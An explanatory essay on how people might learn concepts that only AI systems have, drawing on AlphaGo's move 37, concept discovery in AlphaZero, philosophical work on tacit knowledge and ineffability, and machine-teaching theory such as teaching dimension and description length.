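# Teaching by examples or by explanation: how people can learn concepts that only machines have

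## What a machine-only concept is, and the ways to teach one

People use concepts to sort the world, and they teach each other most of these by talking. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data, or from their own trial and error, also form concepts, and some of those may have no word in any human language. People might be able to learn such a concept from an explanation, or they might need chosen examples, puzzles and practice. Which of these is true is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one.

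The usual example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, and won four. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line of the board, where players rarely do. After the match Google estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

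It is unclear whether anyone could have explained the idea behind move 37, or whether people could only learn it by seeing it played. Any Go player can describe the move as a shoulder hit on the fifth line, but that description doesn't help in deciding when to play another. Professionals have tried to explain more. In September 2016 the American Go E-Journal (2016) announced long commentaries on all five games by Fan Hui, who had faced AlphaGo the year before, and two top-ranked colleagues. Nine years after the match, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, still considered the general concept behind the move not understood.

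The move illustrates the idea of a machine-only concept better than it proves that AlphaGo had one. Hewitt and colleagues claim only that AlphaGo may have had a general concept, some pattern on the board that people had not thought of. The move's rarity does not show that it came from such a concept, because Google gave the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee himself played and which led to his one win. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a later program, KataGo, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same shoulder hit. This suggests that the move was not a quirk of a single program, but it could still have come from calculation alone.

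### Concepts that people have and concepts that they lack

A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps a person or machine sort cases or choose actions in new situations. The phrase "unit of knowledge" comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the game, and tried them out on four grandmasters. Their everyday example of a concept is a beak. Someone who knows what a beak is can recognize one on a bird they have never seen, without needing to know more about feathers or flight.

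A machine-only concept is one that an AI system uses but that people neither use nor have a word for. Both conditions matter because people use some concepts they can't describe. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that native speakers follow grammar rules they would struggle to teach. They use a wider term, "machine concept", for any property whose value is determined by some function of the machine. This includes familiar properties, such as whether a chatbot would refuse a request, and very strange ones, such as whether neuron 1383 fires.

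Schut and colleagues represent what machines know and what people know as two overlapping circles, M and H. "Know" here covers concepts and the abilities that go with them. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know. H−M is what only people know, and M−H ("M minus H") is what only machines know. Machine-only concepts are in M−H, where Schut and colleagues place move 37.

The boundaries of the circles are imprecise. H depends on whose knowledge it includes, since a beginner's H leaves out most of what a grandmaster knows. Chess is a suitable subject because people have studied it for centuries and kept records, which makes some estimate of H possible. Few other subjects have such records. Some concepts also appear to be shared by people and machines but differ somewhat. In 2017, researchers at the AI company OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was favourable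 or unfavourable, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think the label is misleading, because the unit probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has worked out. Kim and colleagues note that a machine's concept can also be partly human. When people train a model and word the request that it grade an answer, the resulting notion of a good answer is partly theirs.

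A machine can also outperform people without having any concept they lack. Schut and colleagues separate three sources of superhuman performance: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. Early chess engines used human knowledge and won by examining vastly more variations than a player can, which people cannot learn to do. People might be able to learn from the other two sources, but these are hard to tell apart in practice. The ideas that Schut and colleagues drew from AlphaZero often combine familiar chess concepts in ways that break with human principles, and the researchers accept that such an idea can count as new even when all the concepts related to it are already known. Move 37 could have come from any of the three sources, since AlphaGo paired trained networks with a search through possible continuations.

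People cannot always learn something from a machine's superhuman performance. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which have given players new intuitions, with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which had not yet given anyone new intuitions.

### How a network can hold a concept without a word

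A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation. In one of the AlphaZero layers that Schut and colleagues searched, the activation has 16,384 numbers, so it marks a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions. A concept can be a direction in that space. The further the activation for a chess position lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

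In a simple example with three numbers, the direction might be v = (1, 0, −1). A position with activation z = (5, 2, 1) scores v·z = (1×5) + (0×2) + (−1×1) = 4. A position with activation (2, 9, 3) scores −1, so the concept is weaker there. The middle number doesn't affect the score because it is multiplied by zero. Schut and colleagues looked for directions with as many zeros as possible, to keep each concept a small unit. They also required the score to be at least as high along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred as along inferior ones, or the reverse for a plan to avoid something. They assumed that concepts take this linear form, which they call a strong assumption, though it has a surprising amount of experimental support. Their search would miss a concept stored in a more complicated way.

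The arithmetic doesn't involve words. AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, and training changed its internal numbers in whatever way improved the results. Some directions do match human ideas. For example, earlier researchers had found counterparts of king safety in chess engines. This is probably because king safety matters for winning, since training gave no reward for matching a term in a chess manual. Language models are a less clear-cut case, because they learn from human writing and have to use words much as people do. But that requirement applies to their output, and the directions inside them can still match no existing word.

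### Five ways to teach the same thing

Suppose a fruit company trains a network on photographs of pears, together with a record of which pears later rotted in the cold store. The network becomes better than the company's sorters at spotting the bad ones, and it does this with a property of the fruit that the sorters do not recognise. (The example is invented, and so are its numbers.)

The easiest method to try is using an existing word. A manager tells the sorters that the network detects overripe pears. They understand at once, but they still classify only 70 of 100 photographs as the network does, the same number as before. The word refers to a concept they already had, which differs from the network's in the other 30 cases. The label "sentiment neuron" could likewise make people think of their own concept of sentiment rather than the neuron's.

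A description built from existing words can do better. "Dull around the stalk while the base still shines, with the speckles bunched together, unless the skin is russet" might bring the sorters to 80. Adding exceptions would make it more accurate on paper, but eventually nobody could apply it to fruit on a moving belt. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description in natural language may exist for any concept, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one". Schut and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that any description will resemble existing concepts because words carry old ideas. That seems too quick, since people often learn new things from familiar words in a new order. With the pears, the more likely problem is that "dull" and "bunched" are vague, and that the sorters may not see the difference the words are meant to describe.

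The company could also coin a word, or neologism, and call such pears "velm". The word alone teaches nobody the concept. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for new words, grant that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. But once the sorters connect "velm" to something, they can ask whether pears from one orchard go velm sooner than others, and they are less likely to confuse velm with overripe.

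With curated examples, a teacher chooses cases and shows them with their answers so that the learner can infer the concept. For instance, the teacher could show pairs of photographs that differ only in whether the pear is velm, and no one would have to put the difference into words. Schut and colleagues used this method with chess puzzles, partly because it avoids the ways a generated explanation can go wrong. But examples can also mislead. If every velm pear in the set happened to lie under the same lamp, a sorter might learn to recognize the lighting instead of the concept. To prevent such mistakes, a teacher has to know something about how the learner thinks.

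In practice with feedback, the sorters judge one photograph at a time and learn after each whether they were right. Having to decide before they see the answer exposes their errors. Several hundred photographs might raise their score to 90. This method requires hours of attention and a reliable supply of answers, and the sorters may end up doing the job well without being able to say what they look for. Tacit knowledge is knowledge like this, which people show in their performance but do not or cannot put into words.

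Most real teaching mixes these methods. A trainer would say "velm", point at the stalk in a few pairs of pictures, and then set the practice. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, called Go style "difficult to encapsulate", but they offered a phrase about flexibility and open-mindedness and then turned to annotated board diagrams. Kim and colleagues propose a mixture that a language model would run by itself. The model would talk with the learner, track what the learner knows and has misunderstood, supply examples, and write quizzes to find the gaps. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. So far this is a research programme with imagined examples and no results.

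### Testing whether the teaching worked

In 1988 Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, set three standards for machine learning, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) revisits. A weak learner improves its own predictions. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner must also communicate its findings to people, which can be tested by checking whether they can use those findings correctly.

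The check is a transfer test: a test on unseen cases, which compares performance after teaching with performance before it, or with that of an untaught group. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, define the effect of a machine's explanation as a subtraction:

effect = (mean score of people who received the explanation) − (mean score of people who taught themselves from examples)

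Both scores come from new cases, and learners are assigned to the groups at random. A claim to have taught something requires at least an effect reliably above zero. The effect can also be negative, as *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) found when it taught people simple games with the help of rules that a program had learned. When the rules were too complex or too laborious to carry out, people did significantly worse with them than without. Comparing the same learners before and after could miss such harm, since practice alone may raise everyone's score. Schut and colleagues, who tested their grandmasters before and after and had no untaught group, note that their results could also be distorted if the later puzzles differed in difficulty or if the players simply learned to expect odd-looking moves.

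To test whether someone has learned the concept, Kim and colleagues would ask them to predict the machine's verdict on a new case. If the machine can't give one, they look at results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. A learner can do well on the first test and badly on the second. For example, a sorter who had learned to copy the network's mistakes would predict its verdicts accurately but still send rotten pears to market.

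Asking learners whether they have understood would be quicker, but it measures only whether they believe they have. A sorter who hears "dull around the stalk" may nod because he has always looked at the stalk, then sort the next hundred pears exactly as before. An explanation can also impress a judge without helping learners. In the 2025 trial, Ai and colleagues analysed the results of 144 people who had learned to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Language models had rated the machine-written explanations above hand-made ones of the kind used in earlier studies, yet people who studied the machine-written explanations did no better than people who taught themselves. Because the judges were not the learners, this result does not directly show how well people believe they have understood an explanation.

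Once there is a test, whether a concept can be explained or only shown becomes a question of degree. The sorters began by agreeing with the network on 70 pears out of 100. A description that takes them to 80 closes a third of the gap, and practice that takes them to 90 closes two thirds. These fractions would differ for other learners. In the circuit trial, brief explanations by experts helped people who had done well on their first attempt, though Ai and colleagues found this in an exploratory split of the sample. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they suspected that only the strongest chess players could learn AlphaZero's concepts. The two methods also take different amounts of time. A good explanation may take an expert a long time to write and each reader a minute to read, while every new learner has to spend the same hours practising. For a given concept, an experimenter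 can hope to find out how much each method teaches, to whom, and how much time it takes.

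## Philosophical arguments about what words cannot convey

People who say they can't put something into words may mean any of four things. First, their language may have no word for it yet. People photographed themselves at arm's length for years before anyone coined "selfie". Second, a description may exist but be too long to use, like the coordinates of every bend in a coastline. Third, words may be enough only when accompanied by a sample. Someone who has never smelled coffee can't learn its smell from a description, but can learn it by sniffing an open jar. Fourth, what the person knows may be an ability rather than a fact, such as how to float on one's back.

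Each obstacle has its own remedy. A speaker can coin the missing word, draw a map of the coast, open the jar, or take the learner to a swimming pool. Obstacles can also occur together. The pear sorters in the earlier example had no word for velm, the list of exceptions grew too long for them to apply, and "dull" meant little to them without a photograph. Most philosophers who have written about the limits of words had only one or two of these obstacles in mind, so an argument may establish one obstacle without establishing the others.

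### Skills, faces and facts

Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell", which became the subject's slogan. His main argument appears in an earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), which starts with cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how. Some ride well despite having a completely mistaken theory of how they do it. Polanyi thinks this happens because people rely on the parts of a skill while attending to the whole, and they often can't describe the parts they rely on. For example, a batsman relies on the bat while watching the ball, and misses if he looks at the bat.

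Polanyi extends the argument from skills to recognition. Any description of a friend fits millions of strangers, yet most people can pick out a friend at a glance. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that gave the police only one clue among others. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which people briefly saw nonsense syllables, some of which came just before an electric shock. They soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were.

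Polanyi claims less than the slogan suggests. He accepts that a study of a cyclist's movements might discover how she balances, but points out that she could ride before anyone had found out. He also explains why a teacher's words need samples. Definitions of words for things in the world ultimately rely on pointing at instances, and the learner has to discover what the instances have in common, which the teacher could not tell them. So Polanyi gives good support to the claims about samples and abilities, and hardly any to the idea that no description exists. He also argues that all understanding is partly tacit, even the understanding of a plain statement. If so, this is as true of understanding a train timetable as of cycling, and a teacher can't use it to predict which concepts will be hard to explain.

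In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) considers abilities, asking what truths a clever chess player knows that a stupid opponent does not. If the clever player passes on every rule, maxim and trick she can think of, and her opponent memorises them all, he may still play stupidly, because he fails to notice when a maxim applies or can't see how to apply it. Another rule about when to use the maxims won't help, since he can apply that one stupidly too. If every intelligent act required a person first to consider a proposition intelligently, and this required considering another, nobody could ever begin.

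Ryle concludes that knowing how to do something can't be reduced to knowing that something is the case, but he says it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He also grants that logicians can extract the pattern common to many good arguments and teach it as a formula to novices, who learn it by heart and later find out how to use it. On this view, a learner will still need practice even if the explanation is complete and correct.

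In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They reject the regress because people can use a fact without first considering it. Someone who knows that a door opens when you turn the knob will normally just turn the knob. They also point out that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammar as "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle", which plainly reports knowledge of a fact. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride.

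This account needs a further condition. Suppose that Hannah can't ride a bicycle, and a friend points at a passing cyclist and says, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." Hannah now knows that this is a way for her to ride, but she still doesn't know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson therefore require her to think of this way of riding under what they call a practical mode of presentation. Many philosophers have found this unconvincing. Noë's *Against intellectualism* (2005) argues that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their thesis seriously, and Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021) describes it as highly contested. Philosophers still disagree even about how to reconstruct Ryle's regress argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*.

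This dispute has limited consequences for teaching. If Stanley and Williamson are right, Hannah lacks knowledge of a fact, but her friend's true sentence did not give her that knowledge. Her friend also had to point at a cyclist to say it. Stanley and Williamson also distinguish knowing how to do something from being able to do it. A pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, although she no longer can. On their theory, what a skilled person knows is always a fact, but someone may still need samples and practice to learn it in the practical way.

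### The laser that nobody could build from the instructions

To learn how a skill passes from one group to another, the sociologist Harry Collins studied seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and five in North America that had helped bring the technique to Britain (*The TEA Set*, 1974). This laser uses carbon dioxide at about atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the first one in 1970. The laser made a good subject because success was unmistakable. Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam could make a laboratory wall smoke.

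Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had hired someone who had worked there. One visit was often not enough. The laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them, so they didn't always know what to tell their visitors. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow this advice found it impossible. But lasers worked at another British laboratory, which had filed its electrodes roughly to a template, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

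In the Physics Today interview, Collins described one thing that physicists picked up from visits. A physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long and had too much inductance (resistance to rapid changes in current), so the laser would not fire. Visitors had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too, without needing to know why it mattered.

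The case is weaker evidence for wordless knowledge than it first appears. "Keep the wire between the capacitor and the top electrode short" is easy to write, but the instructions left it out because people had not realized it mattered. Some physicists also deliberately withheld information. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that its authors have done the work but never contains enough for anyone else to do it. The study does show that instructions can look complete to both writer and reader and still omit something essential. Telephone calls also rely on words, but they could fill some of these gaps because the learner could ask questions.

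A later case depended more on manual skill. Physicists in Moscow had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals ring for a very long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group in Glasgow tried to reproduce this. Much depended on hanging the crystal in a loop of thread so that hardly any energy leaked away. In 1998 members of the group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then worked with them in Glasgow for a week, but they still could not reproduce the result. They succeeded in June 1999, after the Russian had come back for another week. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

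Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that can pass between people in such visits. A host may reveal tricks he would not publish, or mention details he hadn't realized the visitor needed. The visitor may see or feel something that a diagram can't convey, or pick up a habit that neither of them knows is important. People also learn by imitation some things that nobody understands, such as how to form acceptable sentences in their native language.

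Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, classifies tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit. He calls it relational when the obstacle lies in the relation between people, as when one keeps a secret or doesn't realize what the other needs to know. Somatic knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Most skills involve more than one kind. Balancing a bicycle is somatic, while riding it through traffic is also collective, because a cyclist has to know what other road users expect.

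The division changes what the laser study shows, because Collins concedes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. It was tacit "for no deep reason", and someone could have told them, at least a bit at a time. He thinks people could in principle explain somatic knowledge too. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balance, though a learner on a wobbling bicycle has no time to use them. Only collective knowledge is beyond explanation, as far as anyone can foresee. The rule "Do not walk too close to others in the street" is no use without a sense of what counts as too close in a crowd, in a queue or on an empty pavement at night. Language models have since acquired a good deal of this sort of judgement by training on enormous numbers of examples, without anyone having to write the rules down.

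### The case for words

Other philosophers have argued that words can express anything. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle held that "whatever can be meant can be said", and that this follows from the nature of language. He accepted that a language may lack the means at a given time, but held that its speakers can always add new terms or other devices. He also accepted that the right words may not have the effect on listeners that the speaker wants, and that other people may not understand them. Both qualifications matter a great deal to a teacher.

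Jerrold Katz, a philosopher of language, defended a principle of effability in the 1970s: "Each proposition can be expressed by some sentence in any natural language". A proposition is what a sentence states, whatever language the sentence is in. Katz thought this distinguishes human languages from animal signals and from the formal languages of logic. The linguist Edward Sapir had made a similar claim in 1924. Inuit languages lacked the vocabulary for Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, but Sapir thought their grammar had everything needed to express Kant's ideas if their speakers ever wanted to.

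These arguments deal well with missing words. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* explains that speakers can coin a word and define it using words they already have. Katz's principle also puts no limit on the length of a sentence. *Meaningfulness, the unsaid and translatability* (2015) suggests that people can translate anything if they accept some added complexity. That complexity may matter little to a theory of meaning, but a learner may be unable to cope with it. A neural network's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are a finite description of all its concepts, but nobody could learn to sort pears by reading them.

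Linguists have also argued against the principle with examples from particular languages. Many of these disputes are about what a sentence takes for granted, which a translation may lose even if it keeps what the sentence asserts. *Philosophy and Translatability* concludes that the consequences are severe for Katz's exact formulation, but leaves open whether a slightly weaker principle might hold. Even if the original principle is true, it covers only propositions, and someone can grasp a proposition without being able to use it, as Ryle's example of the chess player shows.

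Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) questions whether anyone could have a way of thinking that others are wholly unable to translate. Davidson assumes that such a way of thinking would go with an untranslatable language. But to treat a stream of noises as a language, a listener must have some idea of what the speakers believe and mean, which already involves translating some of what they say. Davidson also argues that people can't understand truth in another language without translation. For example, an English speaker understands what makes "Schnee ist weiß" true by knowing that it is true if and only if snow is white. So it doesn't help to claim that the speakers' sentences fit the facts in a way that outsiders can't grasp, because to fit the facts is just to be true.

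Davidson also considers languages that are only partly translatable. Suppose a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, goes by and your companion admires the "yawl", which is a similar boat with its rear mast placed differently. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word differently from you. To decide which, you have to assume he is right about most other things. Disagreements make sense only against a background of agreement, and Davidson thinks there is in such cases no clear line between having different concepts and having different opinions.

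This is a serious objection to the idea of completely alien concepts, but it allows a speaker to have one concept that listeners lack, provided they share many others. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), doubted even the general argument. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could talk with ordinary adults about many things, but could never understand general relativity. If one of them reasoned like Davidson, he would wrongly conclude that there was nothing he could not understand.

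The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whom Davidson had criticized, replied in 1982 that learning a language is different from translating it. An English speaker could live among people who have a word for a certain kind of animal, learn to pick out the same animals as they do, and still find no English phrase with the same meaning. She would have learned the concept without a translation, and could then borrow the word. If Kuhn is right, people could learn a concept even when their language has no equivalent for it.

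Thomas Hofweber argued in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2017) that it is coherent to suppose there are facts people can't express or even think. One argument for such facts is by analogy. Simpler animals can't represent many facts that people can, so some greater mind might represent facts that people can't. Another argument uses counting. The sentences of a language can be put in an endless numbered list, but the real numbers can't, so there are not enough sentences to state a separate fact about each real number. That gap seems harmless, because the missing facts resemble others that people understand. The analogy raises the more troubling possibility of facts of an unfamiliar kind.

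Hofweber thinks that whether inexpressible facts exist depends on how people use the word "fact". If they use it for things that exist independently of language, some facts may well be inexpressible. But if they use "all the facts" only to generalize over what their own sentences could state, then "there are facts that we can't express" is false because of what the words mean. Hofweber favours this second reading, and in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023) he argues that human concepts can in principle represent every fact. His work leaves inexpressible facts as a coherent possibility, but it gives no reason to think that any particular concept is inexpressible.

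### Why examples can fail as well

If explanation has limits, it is tempting to think that showing people examples will avoid them. Three famous thought experiments suggest otherwise.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing at more rabbits won't settle which meaning is right, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but only after working out how the language expresses "same". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Even if he was wrong about that, a learner may still settle on a different meaning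 from the teacher's.

Nelson Goodman made a similar point about predictions in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" and defined it with a date, for which the end of 2030 will do:

x is grue = x is examined before the end of 2030 and is green, or x is not examined before then and is blue

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a learner who has seen a million of them might conclude either that all emeralds are green or that all are grue. Two learners who drew these different conclusions would agree about every past case but disagree about the first emerald examined in 2031. "Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date, but "green" would seem artificial for the same reason to people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before the date and green things otherwise. They would have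 to define "green" as "grue if examined before the end of 2030, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because they have successfully used it for predictions many times. Learners with a different history could therefore draw a different conclusion from the same emeralds.

The third thought experiment is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil sincerely replies that he is carrying on in the same way. Nothing in his earlier answers ruled this out. For example, the rules 2n and 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) both begin 2, 4, 6, but the next term is 8 under the first rule and 14 under the second. Multiplying the added product by further factors, such as (n − 4), can make the rules agree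 for any number of terms before they differ.

Careful teachers can exclude some wrong answers. They can point to a rabbit's ear and shake their heads, or ask the pupil to continue from 1,000 before they praise him. But each new example leaves other possibilities open.

Wittgenstein's argument applies equally to explanations. If the teacher says "always add 2", the pupil might take this to mean "add 2 up to 1,000, and 4 after that", and he could also misunderstand the words of any further explanation. Collins's study of the laser builders includes a smaller version of this argument, about the letter x in algebra. It means the same in chalk as in ink, stands for different numbers in different problems, and may mean something else in italics. A complete list of such rules would end up resembling a list of every past use of x, which would be no guide to the next one. Wittgenstein concluded that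 people can follow a rule without interpreting it, because they have learned a practice. He didn't consider teaching by examples and practice second best, and said that a teacher who uses them passes on no less than he knows himself.

### How physics students learn to see likenesses

In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn noted that physics students often read a chapter, feel they understand it perfectly, and then can't solve the problems at the end. They make progress by seeing how a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn called these model problems exemplars.

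His main example is Newton's second law, f = ma, where f is force, m is mass and a is acceleration. For a falling object, it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and s is the distance fallen in time t. For a simple pendulum of length l at an angle θ from the vertical, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). For two connected springs, it takes another form. The students all know the formula, but they can't work out from it which forces and accelerations to look for in an unfamiliar situation. They learn this by working through one problem after another, and eventually they see the situations much as other physicists do.

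Kuhn thought discoveries could happen the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope climbs to the same height on another, and he learned to see this as similar to the swing of a pendulum with its weight at a single point. Christiaan Huygens then worked out how a solid pendulum swings by imagining it as many of Galileo's pendulums joined together. Later, Daniel Bernoulli found the speed of water flowing out of a tank by seeing the flow as similar to the swing of Huygens's pendulum.

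This is a reply to the thought experiments about rabbits and emeralds, based on what happens in practice. Kuhn pointed out that students who work through the same problems, in the same profession, do come to agree about most new ones, though he did not show that a set of solved problems fits only one concept. These students have human senses, years of earlier schooling, teachers who mark their answers, and the words as well as the examples. Kuhn says that students learn the two together, and that a law has little content for them until they have seen it applied. His account is based on history and on what students told him, and he didn't compare them with students who had received a better explanation and fewer problems.

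Quine gave a more basic reason why examples can work. In *Natural Kinds* (1969) he argued that nobody could learn the word "yellow" from samples without already finding some colours more alike than others, and that people must be born with some such sense of similarity. Explanations also need common ground, since, as Wittgenstein observed, "this is the king" explains a chess piece only to someone who already knows what a piece in a game is. So neither examples nor explanations work unless teacher and learner already share something, either words they use in the same way or a similar sense of which cases are alike.

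Philosophical arguments don't settle how much a teacher and a learner must share, or whether examples or explanation will work better for a given concept, which depends on the learners, the time they have and the quality of the teaching. Chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, are a standard example of experts who can't say what they see, but only a trial can show whether a beginner could learn the job from a page of instructions. Likewise, a machine's sense of which cases are alike may differ from a person's, and only an experiment can show whether that person can learn the machine's concept from examples, from an explanation, or only from both together.

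## What learning theory says about examples and descriptions

Computer scientists have a mathematical theory of teaching that gives exact answers to some of these questions, though for learners much simpler than people. In this theory, a concept divides a collection of cases into positive and negative, and the learner starts with a list of concepts, any of which might be the right one. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines machine teaching as the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and a given target. Despite the name, either the teacher or the learner may be a person. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, imagine a geologist who can tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart. She can't put this knowledge directly into her students' heads, so she picks out rocks to show them.

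### Counting examples

The oldest measure of how hard a concept is to teach is the teaching dimension, which Goldman and Kearns (1992) defined in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. If C is the class of concepts that the learner considers, and c is one of them, then

TD(c) = the smallest |S|, over all sets S of labelled examples that fit c and no other concept in C

TD(C) = the largest TD(c), over all concepts c in C

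Here |S| is the number of examples in S. The second line gives the whole class the score of its hardest concept.

Suppose a company lines up 1,023 pears from the firmest to the softest, and a network rejects every pear beyond a certain point. There are 1,024 possible cut-offs, counting the two at the ends. A teacher can show the learner the last pear that the network accepts and the first that it rejects. These are next to each other, so no other cut-off fits both. If the learner instead asks about one pear at a time, she can start in the middle and halve the possibilities with each answer, so she needs 10 questions (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Naming the cut-off takes 10 bits, one for each answer. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a learner needs about 1,000 random examples, about 10 questions, or 2 examples from a teacher to place a cut-off to within a thousandth of the scale.

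Picking one neighbouring pair of pears out of 1,022 also conveys about 10 bits, so using two pears doesn't really shorten the message. But nobody needs a unit of softness or a number for each pear. The teacher can just hold up the two pears, provided the learner can feel which is softer.

In other cases a description is much shorter than a set of examples. Suppose the learner knows that at most one pear in a crate of 1,000 is velm, the invented word for pears that will rot in store. If there is a velm pear, the teacher only has to show that one. But if there is none, each example rules out only one of the 1,000 alternatives, so the teacher has to show the whole crate, when the word "none" would have been enough. Goldman and Kearns used a class like this to prove that the teaching dimension can be as high as the number of concepts minus one. They also proved that removing a single concept,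 in this case "none", brings it down to 1. So the number of examples a concept needs depends heavily on what else the learner thinks it might be.

Goldman and Kearns suggest getting around the problem by teaching a similar concept first and then listing the cases where it differs from the target. For example, the teacher could show one pear as the only velm one, then say the lesson was right except about that pear. This works only if the teacher can say something as well as show examples.

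The gap can be far larger than a thousand to one. Servedio (2001) showed in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that some rules combining features with only "and" and "or" stay fairly short as the number of features grows, while the number of examples needed to teach them grows exponentially. With enough features, a rule could fit on a page and still need more examples than anyone could look at in a lifetime.

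Examples suit a different kind of learner. Zhu and colleagues describe an algorithm that separates positive from negative points with a flat boundary, as far as possible from both. Two points, one on each side, are enough to teach it any such boundary, however many dimensions the space has. In the AlphaZero layer with 16,384 numbers, writing down a boundary would take thousands of numbers, but teaching it to this algorithm would take two examples. A chess player couldn't use these examples because she sees the board, not the activation. Each example would also be a list of 16,384 numbers, so counting examples leaves out most of what the learner has to take in.

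### The length of a description

A standard measure of how long a concept's description must be is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes the concept. It depends on the programming language, but changing from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed amount, whatever the concept.

By this measure, no concept in a digital network is strictly indescribable, because the network's printed weights, with instructions for the arithmetic, are a complete description. But a network with ten million weights, small by current standards, would fill 20,000 pages at 500 weights to a page. A sorter who used each weight once per pear, and took ten seconds over each multiplication, would need more than three years without sleep to classify one pear. To be usable by people, a description would have to be much shorter, if such a description exists.

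Most conceivable concepts have no short description. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort 1,000 pears into velm and not velm, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less, so nearly all of those sortings need a longer one. Examples are limited in a similar way. There are fewer than 2⁸⁸ ways to choose up to ten of the pears and label them, so a learner who always draws the same conclusion from the same examples can learn fewer than 2⁸⁸ concepts from ten or fewer examples.

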